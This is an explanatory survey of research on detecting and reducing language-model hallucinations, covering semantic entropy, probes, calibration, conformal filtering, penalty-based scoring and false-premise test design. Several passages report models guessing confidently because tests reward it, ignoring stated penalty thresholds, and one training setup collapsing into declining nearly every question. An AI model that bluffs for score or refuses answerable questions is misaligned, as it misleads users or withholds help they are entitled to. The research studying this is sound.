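A biography may contain a dozen claims, only one of them false. Two accurate biographies can also cover different parts of a life, so grouping whole biographies by meaning would be of little use. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each text into single claims and had a language model write questions that each claim might answer. The original model answered each question three times. The researchers then calculated the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim, and averaged the scores for all questions about that claim.

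The researchers tested the method on 150 claims from biographies of 21 people that GPT-4 wrote. It had a higher AUROC than a version of P(True) and than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) was slightly more accurate only after the researchers discarded the most suspect 20% of claims. The method requires considerable extra computation. A biography had about seven claims on average, so even one question per claim would require about 21 more answers.

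*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a more direct method. It takes 25 complete answers to the same prompt and has an entailment model decide whether each one supports a given claim, contradicts it or does neither. The claim's score is the entropy of the 25 verdicts. If 15 answers support the claim, five contradict it and five do neither, the entropy is about 0.95 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10.

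This saves the extra questions, but the entropy can't distinguish a claim that all 25 answers support from one that they all contradict. The verdicts agree in both cases, so the score is 0. The score is also 0 if none of the other answers mention the claim, as might happen with an invented detail. The paper also applies SelfCheck-Prompt to the same 25 answers. A check of whether the answers support the claim, and not just whether they agree with one another, can distinguish these cases.

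### Asking a chatbot the same question again

People also use agreement as a signal when they doubt an answer and ask again. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, did this systematically for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its 2026 benchmark. Its staff asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They manually assessed several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. One of the five criteria was whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and when the question was reworded.

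Many of the answers were accurate, and Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. Other weaknesses recurred more often. Chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A chatbot can repeat either mistake every day, so a user who asks again may get the same error.

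An earlier trial by Full Fact (2026) shows repeated errors more directly. From February, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about false claims circulating online, just before publishing fact checks of them. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. They asked again after publication. All the models that had mistaken a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window for a real one corrected themselves. But two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II moon mission, and Grok repeated its error about a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant.

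Grok also produced a new error while correcting an old one. It had falsely claimed that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". In the second round it dropped this claim but said that Mamdani was not the mayor. Full Fact lists six errors from the second round, and the other five are repeats.

The trial doesn't measure random variation. The fact checks appeared on the web between the two rounds, and some of the corrected answers cited them, so a changed answer could reflect new evidence. The companies also questioned how well the trial represents ordinary use. Google said that Full Fact had reached outdated models through a channel for developers, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tested it. OpenAI made a similar point about the developer channel and added that the prompts contained links to social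 media posts instead of the images and videos themselves. These objections limit what the trial shows about how often chatbots make such errors, but some models did repeat a false answer after a correction was available online.

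## Confident errors and signals inside the model

A language model can repeat a false answer because it learned a strong association that is wrong for the question. Text about Barack Obama often mentions Chicago, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". The same association leads to correct answers to other questions, such as where Obama taught law. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that such an error arises in the same way as a correct answer. If so, it should be hard to detect from either the model's output or its internal activity.

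A model processes text in layers. When it recalls a fact about a person, the early layers assemble information about the name, the middle layers pass it to the position where the answer will appear, and the last layers pick out the relevant detail. To test whether the model produces errors in the same way, Cheang and colleagues gave two small open-weight models 12,293 incomplete factual sentences. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They call an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

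Llama-3-8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Naming Portland as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston, for example, would be an unassociated error. The model spread its probability over many possible answers when it made unassociated errors, but concentrated it on a few when it made associated errors, as it did when it was right. Associated errors made up 14% of Llama's answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia views and 1% of its answers about those with the fewest. People who mostly ask about well-known subjects could therefore see more of these errors than the overall count suggests.

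### Errors that survive repeated sampling

Semantic entropy measures how widely repeated answers vary in meaning, so it can't flag a wrong answer whose meaning never varies. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took each model's most likely answer to a question and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. They then tested how well each detector distinguished correct answers from consistent errors and, separately, from errors that varied. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models and two question sets.

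| Method | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True), the model's rating of its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, same question set as in training | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

A consistent error usually has a semantic entropy of 0, the lowest possible value. When it does, a correct answer can only look equally or more suspect, which explains an AUROC near or below 0.5.

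On science questions, the larger versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 made far fewer errors that varied between samples than the smaller versions did, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeated sampling can therefore detect a smaller share of the larger versions' errors.

### HACK and errors despite knowledge

A consistent error doesn't show whether the model lacks the right answer or could give it under other conditions. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by the model's knowledge and certainty.

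| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model holds the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model lacks the right answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

To test whether three small open-weight models held the answer to a question, the researchers had each model answer it six times, once with its most likely answer and five times at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a model as holding the answer if all six responses matched the reference and as lacking it if none did, and they dropped the few questions in between. By this test, the models held the answers to about two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia set, and about a third of those in Natural Questions.

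The researchers then asked the known questions again, putting different text before each one. In some prompts they demanded accuracy, and in others they imitated a hesitant user. Another prompt, with deliberate typing errors, described a student called Bob who only needed to pass a test. Others were realistic requests for help, and human raters judged a sample of these to be neutral.

The models now answered between 3.7% and 13.9% of the known questions incorrectly, depending on the model, question set and prompt. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". These are wording-dependent errors, since the model gives the right answer to another version of the prompt. The new prompts also contained one solved example instead of three, so the added text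 may not explain all of the errors.

To check the sorting, Simhi and colleagues tried to correct the errors by steering, or changing the model's internal activity as it answers. They subtracted the average activity during errors from the average during correct answers, then added a multiple of the difference to selected attention heads. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help only where the model already holds the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of errors on unknown questions. The higher rate on known questions supports the sorting, though most errors of both kinds remained.

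Next, they measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated correct answers from errors. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions counted as certain. With the realistic prompts, Llama-3.1-8B answered about 34 of every 1,000 TriviaQA questions wrongly despite knowing the answer, so about 3 to 15 of those errors would also be certain.

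When certainty was measured by token probability, the certain errors from two groups of prompts overlapped by an average of 26% to 41% on Natural Questions, compared with 5% to 14% for randomly chosen errors, so they were not just noise. Training a model to follow instructions seems to make its errors look more confident. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma-2-27B was as certain in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more certain.

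Simhi and colleagues then compared three kinds of mitigation on errors that a model made with high certainty even though it had the relevant knowledge. Prompts meant to improve accuracy, such as those asking the model to reflect on its answer, did worst. Declining to answer when certainty was low worked much less well on these errors than on errors in general, partly by definition, because the test selects errors with high certainty. Probes did better, with little drop from their performance on errors in general. A probe trained on extra examples of these errors did best, but it outperformed existing methods by only 1% to 5%.

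HACK shows that such errors exist, but it doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately induced them and used only questions with short answers. The knowledge test may also miss facts that a model holds internally but never produces in six attempts.

### Training a probe

A probe can give a warning without having the model answer the same question repeatedly, because it reads vectors the model already computes. Building one usually takes four steps.

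1. The model answers many questions, and software records the vector at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the answer.
2. People or software compare each answer with a reference and label it right or wrong.
3. A small classifier learns which patterns in the vectors go with wrong answers.
4. For a new answer, the classifier turns the recorded vector into a suspicion score.

In the simplest version, the score is

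p(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the recorded vector, and the weights w and the constant b come from training. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds the results and b, and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels in the second step with semantic entropy. For each training question, the model gives ten more answers, and software calculates their semantic entropy. The probe learns to predict from a single answer's vector whether this entropy is high or low. Training doesn't require the correct answers, and the system needs no extra samples afterward. The probe's AUROC for predicting high entropy was between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and question set. It was only slightly lower when the probe read the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.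 A system could therefore decline a question or run a search before generating an answer.

To check that the probe responded to uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it was trained without passages. These probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when tested on the question sets used in training, and were 2 to 11 AUROC points better on new sets. They performed worse than methods that sample ten answers. They should also miss consistent errors, because they learn to predict semantic entropy, which is low for such errors.

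### Reading attention patterns

Other detectors use attention weights, the numbers that determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait. The model's answer included a falcon, but the correct answer is gloves and a dagger. In one attention head, the weight on the preceding token was fairly high throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where it dropped sharply.

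Their method, RAUQ, finds the head in each layer that pays most attention to the preceding token on average. It then calculates a confidence for each token i after the first:

cᵢ = α pᵢ + (1 − α) aᵢ cᵢ₋₁.

Here pᵢ is the token's probability, aᵢ is its attention to the preceding token, and α sets the balance between the two parts. A drop in attention lowers the confidence even if the token's probability is high. Low confidence in one token also carries over to the next, so a later token doesn't look safe just because it follows naturally from a mistake. The method averages the negative logarithms of these confidence values over the answer and takes the highest result among the layers it uses. It needs no labeled errors and adds less than 1% to the computation. Across 12 datasets and nine models, it did better overall than competing uncertainty scores.

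A probe can also use attention weights as input. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) treats each attention map as a graph and gives a probe the largest eigenvalues of a matrix describing that graph. The idea is that bottlenecks in the flow of information may accompany hallucinations. *ICR Probe* (2025) combines attention with the changes in the vectors from layer to layer, and its AUROC was at least 0.66 on datasets it was not trained on.

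### Probes on unfamiliar subjects

A developer usually trains a probe on one set of questions and uses it on others. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested how well this works for detectors that read individual neurons. Earlier work had found that fewer than 0.1% of certain neurons in a model were enough to predict its hallucinations. Using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, Vaddi and Vaddi trained a separate classifier on each of six subjects (general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgment and computer code) and tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 when a classifier was tested on the subject it was trained on and 0.563 when it was tested on the other subjects.

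They conclude that different subjects involve different hallucination neurons, but the evidence allows other explanations. The finance task was to classify the tone of a sentence and the code task was to spot a vulnerability, so a wrong answer on either task is not a hallucination in the usual sense. Retraining a classifier on the same data with another random seed also changed many of the neurons it selected. The result still shows that a detector built on trivia questions may be nearly useless on a different kind of task.

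Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, tried to make probes less dependent on the subject. They remove the part of the answer's vector that points in the same direction as the question's vector:

v = h_A − (h_A·h_Q / |h_Q|²) h_Q,

where h_A and h_Q are the vectors of the answer and the question. If the question's vector is (1, 0) and the answer's is (3, 2), for example, the remainder is (0, 2). The part they remove varies most from subject to subject, so a classifier trained on the remainder should transfer better. They trained probes on three sets of general questions and tested them on biomedical questions. For comparison, they also trained and tested probes on biomedical questions alone. The ranges cover four models.

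| Probe | Trained on biomedical questions | Trained on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer's vector | 0.76–0.83 | 0.55–0.64 |
| Remainder only | 0.75–0.80 | 0.72–0.78 |
| Remainder plus the question's vector | 0.81–0.86 | 0.65–0.74 |

The remainder alone transferred best. Adding the question's vector gave the best results within the subject but made transfer worse. The probe may partly be learning from the question which kinds of biomedical questions the model tends to get wrong, which is of little use in other subjects.

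Probes transfer more easily from one style of prompt to another. In the HACK experiments, a probe trained with one style lost less than 5% when the researchers tested it with another.

### Does the model "know" it is wrong?

A probe can predict hallucinations by learning which questions are hard, so its success may not show that the model "knows" when it is hallucinating, although researchers sometimes describe it that way. Kossen and colleagues found that their probes did unusually well on one biomedical set, probably because it contained many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers and so tend to have low semantic entropy.

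*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* compared the leading detector based on internal activity with a rule that flagged every description of a business, without using the answer's text. In the RAGTruth collection, Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its business descriptions but in only about half of its other answers. The rule had an AUROC of 0.71, and the detector scored 0.73 to 0.75. After training on RAGTruth, all the detectors tested were close to guessing on questions from another dataset.

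Cheang and colleagues tested the claim more directly by scoring detectors separately on associated and unassociated errors.

| Detector, on Llama-3-8B | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the answer position | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe of attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Answer's probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

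The number of Wikipedia views, which contains no information about what happened inside the model, detected unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes did, so the probes may mostly be detecting obscure subjects. On associated errors, the probes did better than guessing, but not by enough to be reliable. A model's internal activity therefore seems to be a good guide to whether it is recalling something, but not to whether what it recalls is true.

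Training a model to decline questions ran into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors. It then declined 82% of new questions of this kind, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also declined about 30% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Training it on associated errors instead raised the share of questions leading to such errors that it declined to only 33%.

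If probes relied on self-knowledge, a model's own activity should reveal its errors better than another model's. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes trained on one model's text also detected errors in other models' text. It concludes that the probes mostly capture general features of factuality rather than signals specific to one model. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the question and answer, and trained a probe on that model's activity. A probe of Qwen2.5-7B's own activity scored 0.825 at detecting its consistent errors on science questions. A probe of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.874, and combining the two raised this only to 0.879. Even a probe of a 3-billion-parameter model alone reached about 0.81.

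A second model helps detect consistent errors because models seldom share them. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Misconceptions that many models learned from similar training text would still be hard to detect.

Outsiders can't read the internal activity of most commercial chatbots, which limits where they can use probes. Using a second model also reduces this problem. *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) and *Grounding Probes* (2026) both use an open-weight "observer" model to read another model's text, but their detectors require a source document to compare it with. In *Grounding Probes*, each probe also works with only one observer, and the tests did not cover medicine, law or finance. Tan and colleagues' second model needed only the question and the finished answer.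 They tested it on answers from open-weight models, but a developer could apply the same method to a closed model's answers.

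## Deciding when to answer, check or abstain

After a detector gives an answer a suspicion score, the system still has to decide whether to show the answer, check it against a source, or decline to give one. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, and on how much worse an error would be than a check or a refusal.

### Turning a score into a probability

A developer can convert a semantic entropy score, such as 0.90 nats, into a probability of error by grading a sample of answers and counting how many of those with similar scores were wrong. If 30 of 100 were wrong, the system can treat the next answer with such a score as 30% likely to be wrong.

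Calibration is how closely such percentages match the share of answers that are right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

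Suppose a model is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 45 are right, and 60% confident in 40 answers, of which 20 are right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 15 points in the first group and 10 in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. If the model instead gave every answer a confidence of 65%, its overall accuracy, the ECE would be 0, but the scores would not help anyone choose which answers to check. Developers therefore also need to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, for example with AUROC.

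Models are often well calibrated after the first stage of training and less so after later stages. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but not after. Retrieval doesn't remove the problem. *CalibraRL* (2026), which trains models for RAG, measured an expected calibration error of 0.318 before this training, and many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8.

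### Choosing a threshold

Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It flags 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so only about 30% of its 135 flags are correct.

Whether 30% is good enough depends on what the system does with flagged answers. If it withholds them, the share of shown answers that are wrong falls from 5% to 1.2%, but users lose 95 right answers. Withholding is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 2.4 times (95/40) as much harm as a right answer does good. If the system checks the flagged answers instead, it needs about 3.4 checks for each error it finds. Checking is therefore better when a search takes little time or money and usually settles the question.

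A stricter threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Developers can also set two thresholds, so that the system checks moderately suspect answers and withholds the most suspect ones. They should choose thresholds using questions like those the system will receive, because the error rate and the detector's accuracy can change with the subject.

### Removing doubtful claims with a guarantee

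Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply it to long answers, deleting doubtful claims instead of withholding the whole answer.

1. The developer collects a calibration set of n questions with reliable reference answers.
2. The model answers each question. Software splits the answers into claims and gives each claim a confidence score.
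3. For each answer, the software finds the lowest cutoff that removes every false claim.
4. It sorts these n cutoffs from lowest to highest and picks the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable share of answers containing an error. It then deletes every claim below this cutoff from new answers.

For example, an answer might contain four claims with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, of which only the third is false. The cutoff for this answer must be just above 0.5 to remove the false claim, which also removes the true claim with a score of 0.2. With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the position is (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 90, so the system uses the 90th-lowest cutoff.

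The guarantee depends on the new question coming from the same source as the 99 others. If it does, the cutoff it needs is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 cutoffs. That cutoff therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the chosen cutoff removes all the false claims from the answer. The guarantee holds for any model and any confidence score, but a poor score makes the system delete more true claims.

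Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4. The share of answers without a false claim rose from 30% to 80% on FActScore, which asks for biographies, from 78% to 93% on Natural Questions, and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems. The answers kept most of their claims. In mathematics, however, a later step may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to such chains of reasoning.

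The guarantee no longer holds if the questions change. A developer might calibrate the system on questions about famous people, for which a low cutoff is enough, and then release it to users who ask about obscure ones. More than 10% of answers could then contain errors, and the method would not detect this. The developer would have to collect new questions and grade the system's answers to choose a new cutoff.

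Even when the questions stay the same, the 90% is an average across all of them. If nine in ten questions concern famous people, the system could be right on 95% of those and 45% of the rest and still meet its target. An empty answer also counts as correct, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that anything useful remains. Correctness is judged against the reference, which may contain mistakes.

### Why training produces errors

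Conformal prediction corrects a model's output from outside the model. Kalai and colleagues (September 2025) explain why models give doubtful answers in the first place, pointing to both the first stage of training and tests.

The first part is their lower bound on errors, minus a term δ for the mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text. If δ were large, the model could fit the text better just by scaling the probabilities of its more likely statements up or down. Training is supposed to find such improvements, so it should leave δ small. A model that made no errors about facts it couldn't learn would therefore have to be badly calibrated in this sense.

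The link to facts that appear only once in the training text comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many birthdays in a text appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, some algorithm has an error rate close to this bound.

Besides missing facts, the way a model processes text can cause hallucinations. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. The model processes the word in chunks of several letters, which makes counting hard. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly found one D.

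### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests give a model no credit for saying "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

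They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. For a model whose answer has a probability c of being right, the expected score is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when c is greater than t. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, at t = 0.75 it costs 3, and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. (The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) With a cost of 3, an answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.2, and one that is 70% likely to be right has an expected score of −0.2.

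The rule can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. In the SimpleQA results from Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. At t = 0.75, o4-mini would score −201 points per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −56, though neither model was tested under this rule.

India's engineering entrance exam already penalizes wrong answers, and the American SAT used to. Unlike most earlier work on hallucination, the proposal states the threshold in the question and changes the main tests, such as the programming test SWE-bench, instead of adding a separate one. A developer could then vary the threshold, t, and check whether a model's accuracy on the questions it answers stays above each value. Kalai and colleagues call this property behavioral calibration.

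### Objections to the proposal

Kalai and colleagues argue that better models and web search will not make the rule unnecessary, because some questions have no answer that a model can find, however capable it is. When a search fails, a test that gives no credit for declining still rewards guessing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" disputes the claim that hallucination is inevitable. Its counterexample is a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic, and otherwise says "I don't know". This shows that errors are avoidable in principle, but such a program would be of little use. The counterexample doesn't address the practical question of how many right answers a model must give up to avoid its errors.

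The rule also treats all errors alike, although a wrong drug dose is worse than a wrong birthday. Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties should ideally reflect harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the use and the user. They argue that an arbitrary threshold is still fair if the instructions state it, and that a single model could then be best at every threshold.

The work of Kalai and colleagues shows that the usual grading rewards guessing, but not how much hallucination would fall if the tests changed. Co-author Santosh Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk. The proposal also depends on models being able to estimate their own confidence and act on it.

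### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models act on their stated confidence by telling them how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, up to 100. At a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence. The models still answered nearly every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

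The researchers then applied the rule themselves, withholding the model's answer whenever its stated confidence was too low for the penalty. The table covers penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam. Scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty, and a model that always declined would score 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Score when the model decides | Score with the outside rule |
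|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.580 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.479 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 0.841 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 0.474 | −0.610 | −0.033 |

The outside rule raised the scores of all ten models in the test, so their stated confidence contained information that they had not used. But every score was still below zero, worse than declining every question, because the models were often highly confident in wrong answers.

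Models may still use an internal measure of confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) calculated GPT-4o's confidence from its token probabilities and found that this confidence predicted when the model would decline to answer. When the instructions gave no threshold, GPT-4o declined about half the time at 77% confidence. The two results are compatible if a model has its own threshold but doesn't change it when the prompt states a different penalty.

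### Training models to decline

Researchers have tried to build the scoring rule into reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. TruthRL, an early method, gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, which corresponds to a fixed threshold of 50%. A later method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put a different threshold in each prompt, but the trained model behaved almost the same whatever the threshold.

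He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace this failure to a standard step in training. The software scores several attempts at one question, subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If two attempts are wrong and two decline, a 1-point penalty for errors gives scores of −1, −1, 0 and 0, which become −1, −1, 1 and 1. A 9-point penalty gives −9, −9, 0 and 0, which become the same values. The division removes the size of the penalty, so the model can't learn from it.

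Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. Very large penalties would then dominate training, so RLEC gradually shrinks all the scores at high thresholds. This doesn't change how confident the model must be for answering to have a higher expected score than declining. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions a 4-billion-parameter model declined rose from 19% to 49%. Averaged over eight tests, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, which was still below the 90% threshold.

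The shortfall was largest for obscure facts. With all questions pooled, a larger, 30-billion-parameter model missed its thresholds by 0.1 points on average. On SimpleQA Verified, where it could answer few questions correctly, it missed them by 37 points. A user who asks for 90% accuracy could get it in elementary mathematics but receive mostly wrong answers to difficult trivia questions.

Penalizing errors can also make a model decline almost everything. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a is the model's probability of answering, the score's effect on a is proportional to a(1 − a), as is the effect of a standard safeguard that pulls the model back toward its original behavior. When penalties on hard questions push a toward 0, both effects nearly vanish and the model gets stuck. This failure looks like progress because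 the model's average score rises toward 0 as it stops answering.

Che and colleagues produced this collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They tracked 500 questions that the model answered correctly 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, its typical probability of answering them fell from nearly 100% to below 1%. The collapse didn't happen when they removed the score signal from the hard questions in the training mix. A model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. The collapse requires a training mix on which answering everything loses points. The researchers chose such a mix, so the collapse need not affect every training run.

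One approach is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, then apply a confidence threshold only when people use it. Training rewards right answers and penalizes the squared difference between the reported confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Without the reward for right answers, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence has an average penalty of 0.21, which it could reduce to 0 by always answering wrongly and reporting 0%. With both the reward and the penalty, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it answered at the chosen threshold rose from 47% to about 80%.

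A developer can therefore change the threshold without retraining the model. RLEC also lets developers change it, but through the prompt. For RAG, *CalibraRL* combines the two ideas. It rewards well-calibrated confidence and adjusts the reward for declining to answer according to how often the model answers that question correctly on other attempts.

### Questions that nobody could answer

A confidence threshold is meant for questions that have a right answer. Some questions have none or omit something essential, as when a user asks how much medicine to give a dog without stating its weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. These included questions with missing details, unclear intentions, false assumptions, unknown or outdated answers, and answers that depend on personal opinion. A reply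 counted as abstaining if it withheld a definite answer or pointed out the problem, for example by asking for the dog's weight.

Larger models were hardly better than small ones at abstaining from unanswerable questions. Training models to reason lowered the share of these questions on which they abstained by an average of 24%. The share fell even in mathematics and science, which developers had specifically trained them on. Some reasoning models expressed uncertainty while working through a question but then invented the missing detail and gave a definite answer. Allowing more reasoning generally made this worse. A carefully written instruction helped but didn't solve the problem.

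A language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between the tested models mean little. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to say so. If that is right, training could focus on getting models to say when they detect that a problem is unsolvable.

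### A low hallucination rate can hide a lack of knowledge

AA-Omniscience applies a penalty like the one Kalai and colleagues propose, but fixes it at 1 point, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. Jackson and colleagues give models no documents or search tools and tell them to answer only if confident. The net score is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions,

so it ranges from −100 to 100. In the original test of November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

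The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not fully correct, so it can be low even if a model gives more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%, one of the lowest in the original test, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly. Its wrong answers therefore made up about 22% of all responses.

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower without having become worse. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the new version despite a hallucination rate of about 57%, compared with 4% for the two Gemini 4 models with the lowest rate.

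The next table compares a model that has Fable's figures with two invented models that share a rate of 5%. It is based on 100 questions, with no partly correct answers. The last column uses the penalty for t = 0.75.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score, error costs 1 | Net score, error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable's figures | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 | 43 |
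| Knowledgeable and cautious | 60 | 2 | 38 | 5% | 58 | 54 |
| Little knowledge, many refusals | 20 | 4 | 76 | 5% | 16 | 8 |

The hallucination rate doesn't distinguish the two invented models, although one gives three times as many right answers as the other. The net score does distinguish them, but its ranking depends on the penalty for errors. The model with Fable's figures ranks first if each error cancels out one right answer, and the cautious model ranks first if each error cancels out three.

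## Testing with false premises, invented details and user pressure

A model that declines to answer when its uncertainty is high can still give a false answer if it doesn't detect a mistake in the question. For example, "Why did engineers move the Eiffel Tower from Lyon to Paris?" assumes that the tower once stood in Lyon. A model that accepts this has to invent a reason. Researchers write such questions to find out which falsehoods a model accepts, and how often.

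### How to build a test

A test of this kind takes five steps.

1. Choose a falsehood and confirm that it is false. For an invented name, this means checking that nothing real has the same name.
2. Put the falsehood into a request that sounds natural.
3. Decide in advance what counts as a good response, such as correcting the mistake, saying that the detail can't be established, or declining.
4. Write a control, an honest request that differs from the misleading one as little as possible.
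5. Give the model both requests and score them separately.

The table gives an invented example of each common kind.

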